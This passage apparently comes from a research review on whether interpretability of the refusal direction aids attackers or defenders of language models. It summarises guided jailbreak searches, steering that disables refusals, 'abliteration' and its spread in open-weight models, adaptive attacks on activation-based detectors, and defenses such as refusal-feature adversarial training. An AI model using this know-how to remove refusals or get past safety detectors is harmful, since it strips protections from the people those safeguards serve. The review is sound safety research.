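Attackers cannot freely fine-tune a deployed model, so interpretability might help them more here. But an automated search can exploit a model's internal mechanisms even if nobody has described them. Arditi and colleagues examined a string of text, found by an ordinary automated search, that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. The study covered only one model and one such string.

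Three studies have tested whether knowing about the mechanism improves the search:

- Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, reported success rates of 80% to 91% for their best informed method on four models with 1 billion to 3 billion weights, against 0% to 85% for an uninformed search.
- Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, found that early refusal signals cut the time per search step by 60% to 72% on a model with 27 billion weights, but that the guided search succeeded on 79% to 82% of requests and the unguided one on 89%.
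- Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, got a Llama-2 model to avoid refusal wording on 91% of requests with a guided search and 76% with an unguided one, but automated judges rated at most 9% of the guided answers harmful.

The first result is the most favorable to interpretability, but it comes from very small models, and success depended on the kind of insight used. A variant that targeted particular components of the network succeeded on only 14% to 34% of requests on three of the models. It appeared to do well on the fourth, but targeting randomly chosen components worked about as well.

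In the second study, the attacker accepted a lower success rate in exchange for speed. At the reported times, 50 steps would take about 14.5 minutes per request with the unguided search and about 4 minutes with the fastest comparable guided search. The time saved would help someone preparing thousands of inputs but would hardly matter to someone who needs only one. The number of steps needed also varied widely between runs, so the total time may not fall by the same proportion as the time per step.

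As a check, Collu and colleagues reversed the signal guiding the search so that it favored inputs it should have avoided. On two smaller models, the reversed search still succeeded on at least 89% of requests, so the information about refusal contributed little to the attack's success there. On the 27-billion-weight model, the search succeeded only about 30% of the time when guided by the earliest layer and about 80% when guided by a later one, which suggests that good information matters more when a model is harder to attack. However, the researchers reported the reversal only for the smaller models.

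The third study also achieved a 33-fold speedup, but this came from a general improvement to the search that used no knowledge of refusal. An attacker could adopt only that improvement and get the largest benefit in the paper without any interpretability.

For attacks on a service, it matters most whether an input prepared on one model works on another. Collu and colleagues prepared inputs on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and tried them on the 27-billion-weight one. The unguided inputs succeeded 15% of the time, and the guided ones between 10% and 38%, depending on which layer supplied the guidance. Most guided versions beat the unguided search. Guidance gave no such consistent advantage to inputs prepared on a small Llama model. Interpretability may therefore help some attackers who practice on a related model, such as an older copy of the deployed one.

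### Random disturbances as a control

When an informed attack weakens refusals, the attacker's understanding of them may not be the reason, because disturbing the network almost anywhere might have the same effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel* using steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. Developers use steering to change a model's style or behavior without retraining it. The researchers added random directions to several open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights.

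The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, and that steering with directions that represent interpretable concepts added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The later conference version gives a lower range of 1% to 13% for random directions and describes the interpretable ones as comparably harmful. Knowing what a direction represents therefore gave no clear advantage in the newer results, at least when the concept was unrelated to refusal.

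Suppressing the refusal direction itself left Llama-3 8B refusing only 1% of harmful requests, a much larger effect than random steering had on any model. The two studies used different interventions and measures, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Random steering is also a weak baseline. Comparing against it shows that knowing the direction helps an attacker who can only alter activations, but a real attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model.

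The random directions did not work simply by resembling the refusal direction. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to any given one, with a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The disturbances were often one and a half to two times the average size of the activations, and disturbances that large can evidently interfere with refusal in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an interpretable direction that defeated one refusal often failed on other requests, which would be unexpected if all the directions acted on a single mechanism.

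Other steering studies confirm that refusals are easy to damage by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering with directions learned from harmless data, such as examples of a particular output format, also weakened refusals and made jailbreaks more successful. This gives attackers an opportunity, and it means a developer who steers a deployed model to improve it may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

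The damage is partly predictable, though. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), earlier research found that the more closely a steering direction resembles the refusal direction, the more safety the model loses. Removing the resemblance did not fully restore safety, so it seems that the refusal direction explains part of the damage from steering and general fragility explains the rest.

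### Small models, no filters and chosen baselines

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. The largest that Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion weights, and none of the three search studies used a model with more than 27 billion. The evidence on how results change with model size is mixed. Collu and colleagues found guidance more useful on their largest model. Cakar and colleagues found that their fast search, which used no guidance, got past refusals 34% of the time on a Gemma model with 4 billion weights and never on one with 12 billion. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but they did not test this.

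The experiments also tested models without the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed service. This is realistic for an attacker running their own copy of a model, but the results probably overstate how often the same attacks would succeed against a deployed service.

In the search studies, the inventors of the new attack also chose and ran the attack they compared it with. Cakar and colleagues stopped both the guided and the unguided search after 200 steps, and by then the judges rated none of the unguided search's answers harmful. But they also cite the inventors of the unguided search as reaching 88% success on the same Llama-2 model with enough steps. Some of the apparent advantage of guidance may therefore come from stopping the unguided search early. Guidance could still help an attacker with little computing power, but the study does not show that the advantage would last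 with more computation. Che and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including an attack whose details most of them did not know.

Finally, a model that stops refusing may still not give useful help. Arditi and colleagues published an example in which a model with its refusal direction suppressed answered a request for weapon instructions with a recipe for something harmless. Young found that counting refusal phrases, a common shortcut, gave results that differed from an automated judge's assessment by an average of 7 percentage points per model. Young also cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

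## Experiments on repairs guided by internals

A repair based on interpretability has to beat ordinary safety training, just as an attack based on interpretability has to beat fine-tuning to be worth an attacker's trouble. In ordinary safety training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which requires no knowledge of how the model refuses. A fair comparison uses the same examples and about the same computing time for both kinds of training. It then measures how often attacks succeed and also how useful the model remains, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak.

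### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Soon after researchers described the refusal direction, others based a repair on it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first looked for a common cause behind different jailbreaks. They compared models' activations on harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak, some found by automated search and some written by people. In all three models, each kind shifted the activations away from the "refuse" end of the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

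If jailbreaks work by suppressing one direction, a developer can prepare for them by suppressing it during training:

1. The developer computes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. The model processes a harmful request from the training set while the training program removes the part of its activations that lies along that direction. The program leaves some harmful requests untouched.
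3. The program adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely.
4. The model also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, with nothing removed, so that it does not learn to refuse everything.
5. Every four steps, the developer computes the direction again, because training changes the activations.

In the earlier toy model, harmful requests averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Removing the refusal direction turns both averages into (0, 1), so that model could no longer distinguish the two kinds of request. A real model has thousands of other activations, and the training pushes it to use them too. The refusal direction is removed only during training, and the model runs normally afterward.

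Yu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. They also included a method that searches for the most damaging disturbance to each input and trains the model to withstand it, which requires no theory of refusal. The cost column counts passes, meaning runs through the model's layers in either direction:

| Version of Llama-3 8B | Success of automated search | Success of rewriting by another AI model | Success of suppressing the refusal direction | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered | Passes per training step |
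|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27% | 30% | 53% | 97% | none |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28% | 29% | 51% | 96% | 2 |
| Training against searched-for disturbances | 12% | 16% | 37% | 97% | 22 |
| Training with the direction suppressed | 13% | 12% | 10% | 98% | 2.5 |

Ordinary training barely changed the success rate of these attacks. Training with the direction suppressed cut it by more than half and required only 25% more passes through the model. The model then scored 65.2% on a general knowledge test, compared with 65.0% after ordinary training and 65.9% before either kind of training. On the other two models, from Mistral and Google, ordinary training helped more, but training with the direction suppressed did at least as well against every attack. This is good evidence that knowledge of a model's internals can improve a repair with nearly the same amount of computation.

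The informed method's main advantage over the search-based method is efficiency. It gave similar protection against automated search with about a ninth of the passes. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller difference, with simulated attacks taking 0.24 seconds through the refusal direction and 0.85 seconds with a method that searches for the disturbance. Efficiency was also the main gain for attackers who used the refusal direction instead of fine-tuning.

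The 10% figure for suppression makes the method look more effective than it is, because the test used nearly the same operation that the model was trained against. The repaired Llama model also remained vulnerable to some inputs that made it answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

### Backup mechanisms and hidden directions

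A model that has learned to refuse without one direction may come to depend on another. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) therefore train the model in rounds. They find a refusal direction, suppress it and train the model until it refuses without that direction. They then find the direction the model now relies on, suppress both and train again. They aim to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that losing one is not enough to make it comply.

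Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, this reduced the average attack success rate to 1.6%, while the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. The results for Llama-2 7B show why both numbers are necessary. Ordinary refusal training cut the average attack success rate on that model from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the share of harmless, risky-sounding requests that the model answered from 72% to 30%.

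Someone with a copy of the weights can also compute a new direction after the repair, using different examples or a different layer. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that earlier defenses are tied to the particular estimate they trained against. Their own method tries to make any such estimate uninformative. It measures how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests:

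separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances).

Suppose harmful requests score 3 on average along the direction, harmless ones score 1, and each group has a variance of 0.5. The separability is 2² / 1, or 4. If training moves the harmful average to 1.2, the separability falls to 0.2² / 1, or 0.04, so removing the direction removes little that distinguishes the groups. The method also trains the model to keep giving its original refusals and helpful answers, so whatever makes it refuse has to lie elsewhere.

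Brugere and colleagues retrained six published defenses, including the one from Yu and colleagues, on eight models with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They tested these and their own defense against five attacks. The attacker could choose the examples, the layer and the strength of the intervention. The researchers also scored whether answers were coherent and direct, because gibberish would count as safe if they scored only for harm. Their method had the best average score, though they designed both the method and the test.

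This kind of repair may make monitoring harder. If harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, a probe that reads that direction also stops working. The developer may be able to train a probe to find the difference elsewhere in the activations, but an attacker with the weights may be able to find it too.

Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Fine-tuning may therefore still be an option for someone who has a copy of the model.

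Another way to protect the direction is to disguise it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited the weights to replace the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes, then adjusted the later layers to compensate. After an attack, the edited Llama-3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unedited model. Gemma-2 9B scored 14.70 points higher, but it lost more of its usefulness and gave harmful output about as often as before.

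### Changing the examples instead

Developers may get some of this protection just by changing the training examples. Standard refusals are short and alike, which may lead a model to represent refusal compactly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) tested training on longer refusals. Three small models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests after an attempt to remove the refusal direction. The attempt also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.5 to 5.2 points. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), suppression lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points when the training refusals began in 8 different ways, and by up to 37.5 points when they began in 16.

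These methods are a stronger baseline than refusal training with uniform answers. They also make it harder to judge how much credit interpretability research deserves, because the training needs no access to activations but the idea came from studying them. A developer who has read about the refusal direction can benefit without employing any interpretability researchers.

Safety data can enter even earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of such data survive the removal of a model's refusals in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They used versions of a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers had added safety measures in stages. The developers kept only text that a classifier rated safe, rewrote unsafe passages to be educational or cautionary,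 labeled harmful material and added dialogues containing refusals.

The version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused harmful requests most often before the attack but answered many of them afterward. A model's refusal rate before an attack is therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals it will lose.

The evidence comes from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per model. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal-only training is easy to neutralize, but none of the staged versions used refusal dialogues without the other data. The attack may also have been weak, since it had no effect on the Qwen3 comparison model.

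### One analysis used for attack and defense

The clearest case of one analysis helping both attackers and defenders is a study of jailbreak suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless text that an automated search adds to a harmful request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma model and asked why some work on many more requests than others.

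Just before a chat model starts its answer, it processes a few fixed markers that separate the user's text from the reply, and it gathers information from the user's text at these positions. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful jailbreak suffixes supplied an unusually large share of that information and crowded out the harmful request. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the markers, the jailbreaks consistently failed. The suffixes that worked on the most requests supplied the largest shares.

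The mitigation takes the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the markers and reduces each to a tenth of its strength. It requires no training and applies to every request, so the developer does not need to know which requests are attacks. On test prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the mitigation, the attack success rate fell to 9% on the Gemma model, 16% on a Qwen model and 24% on a Llama model. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and ratings of the models' ordinary answers by about 1 to 2 points.

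The researchers also used the insight to improve the attack without additional computing. The share of harmful requests on which an average suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma, from 2% to 9% on Llama and from 35% to 39% on Qwen.

The mitigation had the larger effect, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. The first counts successes on a fixed set of prompts, and the second measures how widely a new suffix works. In the main experiments, the researchers tested the mitigation only on suffixes prepared without knowledge of it. They did not compare it with ordinary safety training. Because the mitigation acts while the model runs, it can protect a deployed service but not a copy of the model that someone runs without it.

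In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that jailbreaks change in a model. They spent about $500 having language models write roughly 2 million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. They computed a direction for each pair and found which directions jailbreak suffixes shifted most. They then steered the model the opposite way while it answered.

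The average score, which runs from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one, fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering in random directions lowered the scores only to 0.377 and 0.332, so it accounts for about a third of the improvement on Qwen and very little of it on Llama. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering can weaken refusals. Here it also weakened some jailbreaks, perhaps because the suffixes depend on finely tuned activations.

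The steered models refused 0% to 0.6% of harmless prompts on safety grounds, no more than before steering. This is encouraging, but the prompts were everyday instructions, so the test does not measure how often steering would make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Excessive refusal usually appears with those requests.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a defense

Defense studies often report an average over several known attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works best. On the Mistral model that Yu and colleagues repaired, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded on 17%, 22%, 29% and 7% of requests, an average of about 18%. An attacker who tried all four on each request would succeed at least 29% of the time, and about 56% of the time if the attacks succeeded independently. The true figure is probably between these, since different attacks tend to succeed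 on the same requests.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs an attack against it, can do even better. A defense may have blocked the known attacks only because they weren't designed to get past it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites an earlier study in which researchers made only three changes to an attack from a well-known training-based defense's original evaluation, and then defeated the defense every time.

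Their own study examines JBShield, a detector that looks for two signals in a model's activations. JBShield had reduced attack success to 0% in some published tests, but an attack designed with knowledge of the detector succeeded an average of 46% of the time on Llama-3 8B.

Derya and Sunar then built a new detector based on traces that their attack left in the activations. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at the last five input positions in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per request. They used 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests to estimate the typical values of these numbers for each group. The detector flags a new request that is far from both groups, on the principle that a disguised harmful request resembles neither an undisguised harmful one nor a harmless one. The distance accounts for normal variation, so a small difference counts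 for more in a number that usually varies little between requests.

Ordinary requests of both kinds had a median distance of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for the inputs that had beaten JBShield. The new detector caught all 164 of those inputs at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, which would mean 50,000 mistaken flags per million. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, it caught 133.

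Derya and Sunar next attacked their own detector with full knowledge of the model, the detector and the threshold. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the one that had defeated JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, because changes that suppressed refusal tended to leave the activations unlike those of a harmless request. An outsider attacking a private service would normally know less.

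On one set of natural-sounding jailbreaks, the new detector did worse than JBShield, catching 58% rather than 77%. But it needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs about 30 of each kind. All the tests used one model, and the adaptive attackers searched only for suffixes. Other researchers have got past similar statistical detectors by directly manipulating a model's internal representation of the input, which a customer of a chat service cannot do. It is unknown whether the new detector would withstand that kind of attack.

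### Looking inside a model to find faults

A developer has to find a weakness before repairing it. Researchers have begun to give this search to AI agents, which can test a model's behavior, examine its internals or do both. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading internals do not clearly help these agents. They cite an experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) in *Would this change your answer?*.

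Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of surprising model behavior from ordinary use and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Agents then had to predict, from a record of the original conversation, whether a change to the prompt would alter the behavior. Some could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations.

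None of the tools improved the agents' predictions on either of the two target models, and this held for agents from all three companies. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. One tool's descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The descriptions sometimes helped, but about as often they missed what mattered or misled the agent.

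Other tests are somewhat more favorable. Karvonen and colleagues note that all three tools had helped in earlier exercises, where researchers trained a model to hide a behavior and asked an agent to find it. In *AuditBench* (2026), tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models with hidden behaviors and made little difference on others. The best tools that used only inputs and outputs did better. *Pando* (2026), however, reports negative results even in a simplified setting, where models had learned artificial decision rules that conversation alone could not reveal.

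These results weaken the case that reading internals helps developers in every audit. They are less informative about repairs, because Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activations but not change them. An agent that could intervene might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The work on refusal depended on such interventions, since researchers established the role of the refusal direction by suppressing and restoring it.

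Reading internals can also mislead a developer about whether a repair has worked. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis covering 30% of a model's computations may miss a dangerous mechanism in the other 70%, and that a backup mechanism may emerge after a developer removes the first. A developer who finds no trace of a weakness inside a repaired model therefore still has to test the model with attacks. Barez and colleagues also recommend stating how much of the model an analysis covered.

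### What would show an advantage for developers

Publishing a finding can inform both attackers and developers, so an experiment on who gains should do the same. It would test four combinations on the same model, as in this invented example:

| Attack success rate | Ordinary repair | Repair guided by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 40% | 10% |
| Attack guided by the finding | 55% | 25% |

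A defense study that tests only ordinary attacks would report that attack success falls from 40% to 10%, while an attack study that leaves out repairs would report a rise to 55%. If both sides use the finding, success falls to 25%, and the developer has the advantage. If it were 45% instead, the attacker would have gained, even though the repair still worked.

The result would be convincing only if the ordinary repair were strong, with varied refusals and the same data and computing time. The informed attacker would need to be able to study the repaired model and reapply the same interpretability method. Both repaired models would have to answer about the same share of harmless requests that sound risky. If the attacker has a copy of the weights, the ordinary attack should be fine-tuning. Ben-Tov and colleagues built both an informed attack and an informed mitigation, so a natural first experiment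 would be to test one against the other, with an ordinary safety-trained model for comparison.

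## Measured use of refusal removal on open-weight models

Experiments that test what an attack can do don't measure how many people use it. The refusal direction is one of the few interpretability findings whose public use researchers can track, because people who remove a model's refusals often upload the modified model and advertise the change. Users soon began calling the method "abliteration."

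The most detailed count so far is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, using 55 keywords in several languages, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, each usually holding one model or dataset. A language model then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The rest were datasets for removing safeguards and blends of several models.

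An "original" in this count is any model whose safety behavior someone has deliberately altered by abliteration, fine-tuning or another method. Two uploads of the same weights count twice, and the count probably misses models whose uploaders did not advertise the change. Nobody checked the language model's sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Separate tests suggest that the labels are usually accurate. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories through a similar keyword search and tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, they complied with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. A language model judged the answers here too, but its judgments of compliance matched manual ones in 99.7% of the 300 cases Sokhansanj checked.

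### Why copies outlast the original

Most people cannot run a large model at full precision on their own computers. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on ordinary hardware, usually with a small loss of quality. The people who compress models are mostly different from those who remove the safeguards. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of original models with safeguards removed and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

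Redistributors made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but the number varied widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, copies remain in other accounts and on other download services. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Deleting an account that redistributes models also has limited effect. One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of the models persist elsewhere, but does not report how many.

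Even so, three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. A hosting company that acted against a few such accounts would make these models harder to find in a convenient form. But it could not recall files people had already downloaded, and other uploaders could take over because compression is routine.

Redistribution also lets people benefit from the original finding without applying it themselves. Once one person has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, everyone else can download it. The "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who can apply a published insight but not discover it therefore matters less here.

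### From a paper to a packaged tool

Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in 2024. At first, using their result required some knowledge of language model internals, but other people soon wrote scripts for it. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had identified 548 models made by abliteration. The uploaders of 180 of these models named the script they had used, and they named only six different scripts. Many users were therefore relying on someone else's code.

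In late 2025 a developer released a tool that automated the whole process. According to 10a Labs, the tool produced none of the originals published in October 2025 but 132 of those published in November, or 55.5% of that month's total. In early 2026 its share was 54%. The number of known producers grew from about 640 before the release to over 1,055.

| | 22 months before the tool | 4.5 months after |
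|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | 89 | 338 |
| Made with the tool | 0 | about 183 |
| Made in other or unrecorded ways | 89 | about 155 |
| New producers per month | about 29 | about 92 |

The first row comes from 10a Labs, and the others are estimates from its totals that assume the tool's share stayed near 54% throughout. People who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

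This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that people need less skill to use code than to use a scientific insight. Even after the paper and the early scripts came out, fine-tuning remained the more common way to remove safeguards. The July 2025 count found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 abliterated ones, although fine-tuning had a head start of more than a year. By May 2026, abliteration had become the more common method on Hugging Face, according to research cited in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. The site then listed over 6,000 abliterated models, many of them probably copies, up from about 600 in 2024.

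### How much of the growth to attribute to the tool

The timing is good evidence that the tool increased production. If it had merely replaced older methods, the number of models made in other ways should have fallen, but about 106 were made in November 2025, compared with an earlier monthly average of 89. Production was also not already accelerating, since Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the months before September 2025 and attributed this to a shortage of notable new models to modify.

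However, the tool may not explain the whole increase. The models attributed to it in the table make up about three-quarters of the rise from 89 to 338 a month. Some of the rest may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all originals had no information about how they were made, and another 17% were abliterated with an unidentified tool or script. But new open-weight models may have appeared at the same time and given producers more to work on. An average over 22 months also does not show how fast production was rising or falling just before the release.

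Interpretability is less responsible for the practice as a whole. Lin and colleagues date the growth in uncensored models to April 2023, about a year before Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction. New uploads rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. These figures include compressed copies and some models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. Even so, people wanted models that would not refuse, and were already making them by fine-tuning before that work was published.

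The growth in applications is even harder to attribute to the tool. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model without safeguards. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the growth of a registry that makes models easy to install. The registry appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in that of 14%.

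Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of models, mainly because that registry offers it by default. Application developers evidently already had enough models, and a tenth refusal-free version of the same model adds little to the first. Automating refusal removal would matter more if it made a usable copy of each new model available sooner, or produced one for models that nobody would otherwise have modified. 10a Labs did not measure either effect.

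### Why users prefer it, and what the models lose

Neel Nanda, who supervised the research on the refusal direction, said in a discussion of the work that it was unclear why people preferred abliteration to fine-tuning. He later guessed that abliteration was easier and cheaper, and that good software libraries and tutorials had helped.

People may choose abliteration over fine-tuning because it needs no example answers and the tool makes the remaining decisions for them. Effectiveness does not seem to explain the choice. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful prompts to a sample of 12 models made by each method. The fine-tuned models answered 78% of them and the abliterated ones 68%, but the abliterated models came from originals that refused more often, so the increases were almost equal, at 57 and 56 percentage points. Fine-tuning is also inexpensive. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism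 journal, calls it the cheapest route and cites a case where researchers removed nearly all refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

Users might also prefer abliteration if it did less damage to a model's other abilities. The damage to general knowledge is small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions before and after suppressing the refusal direction. One score fell by 2.1 percentage points, another fell by 0.2, and the other four rose slightly. Mathematical ability can decline more. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one small model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 52%, while two other models lost at most 4.5 points on any test.

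Tests of ability can miss changes in judgment. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open-weight models with their abliterated versions. Each model received the same information about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. None of the four models refused in any of the 21,600 decisions, so fewer refusals can't explain the difference. One abliterated version was also slightly less confident than its original, and the other was more confident. Both still followed instructions about as well as before, and none of the four models showed any skill at predicting prices.

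A bias toward optimism may not matter to a criminal who wants a model to write scam messages, but it matters more to someone who wants the model to make decisions during a long task. Fafuła did not include fine-tuned versions, so the experiment cannot explain why users prefer abliteration.

### Counting malicious applications

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, generating malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Across the whole set, the most common functions were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document processors (16%).

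A language model made this classification in one pass without human checks, as with the models. The boundary is especially hard to draw for cybersecurity, since a program that looks for weaknesses in a network can help the network's owner or an intruder.

Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure when they examined an earlier, smaller set of 229 GitHub applications built on uncensored models. They judged that most had benign purposes and that 14, or about 6%, were designed for malicious services. All 14 offer role-play or storytelling with "not safe for work" content, and one of them imitates Hitler. The two studies used different definitions and search methods, and the mix of applications may have changed between them. The 25% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the share of developers who present their applications in a way that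 suggests harmful use.

Neither percentage measures harm. An application on GitHub may have no users, and one criminal can do a lot of damage with a general chatbot that nobody would classify as malicious. Download counts are not much better as a measure. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of modified models, but the same person may download a model again for each new computer or cloud session. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

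Direct evidence of misuse is scarce because people run these models on their own computers, where developers cannot see the requests. NPR gives only anecdotes, such as a user on one cybercrime forum who recommended the automated tool to someone who wanted a model's help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. CTC Sentinel cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, but does not separate modified models from ordinary chatbots that failed to refuse.

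The counts also leave out defensive uses. Security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks, and law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The counts also exclude developers who used the same finding to strengthen their models, though there is little public sign that companies releasing weights have done this. The *CTC Sentinel* article reports no known major open-weight release, as of July 2026, whose developer had published a test of how well its safeguards resist removal. Companies could run such tests privately, so this is weak evidence about what developers know, but outsiders can see attackers' use of the finding much more clearly than defenders' use.

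### Stolen frontier models

There is little public evidence about stolen copies of the most capable private models, often called frontier models. Producers concentrate on models that people can run at home, and 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs data have 3 billion to 8 billion weights. A frontier model may be hundreds of times larger. Researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, but *CTC Sentinel* describes the results at that scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, the successor to K2, in July 2026, it was not publicly known whether the new model's safeguards would resist removal.

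The attackers would also be different. Anyone able to steal and run a frontier model probably has the skill to fine-tune it, so a tool that makes removal easy for beginners would help them less. A thief would need to succeed only once and would have little reason to upload the result, so a count of public repositories would miss the theft. If the weights leaked to the public, copies would be very hard to eliminate, judging by the history of open-weight models, although such large files are harder to store and share than those in the 10a Labs data.

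A thief's gain from stealing a model also depends on what is already available for free. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading private ones. A stolen copy of a leading private model would give an attacker the abilities gained in that time, which could be decisive in some fields. In a joint British and American evaluation of cyberattack skills, reported by *CTC Sentinel*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Counts of modified open-weight models do not show how much of that advantage a stolen model would keep once its safeguards were removed, or whether it would keep more after abliteration than after fine-tuning.

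## Retraining and monitoring in deployed services

A stolen copy of a model stays the same, while the developer can retrain the deployed model, add monitors that are not in the stolen file, and study attacks as they arrive. These measures don't hinder someone who only wants to run the copy. The developer's advantage against attacks on the service depends on how long attacks take to build, how soon the developer changes the model, and how many attacks still work afterward.

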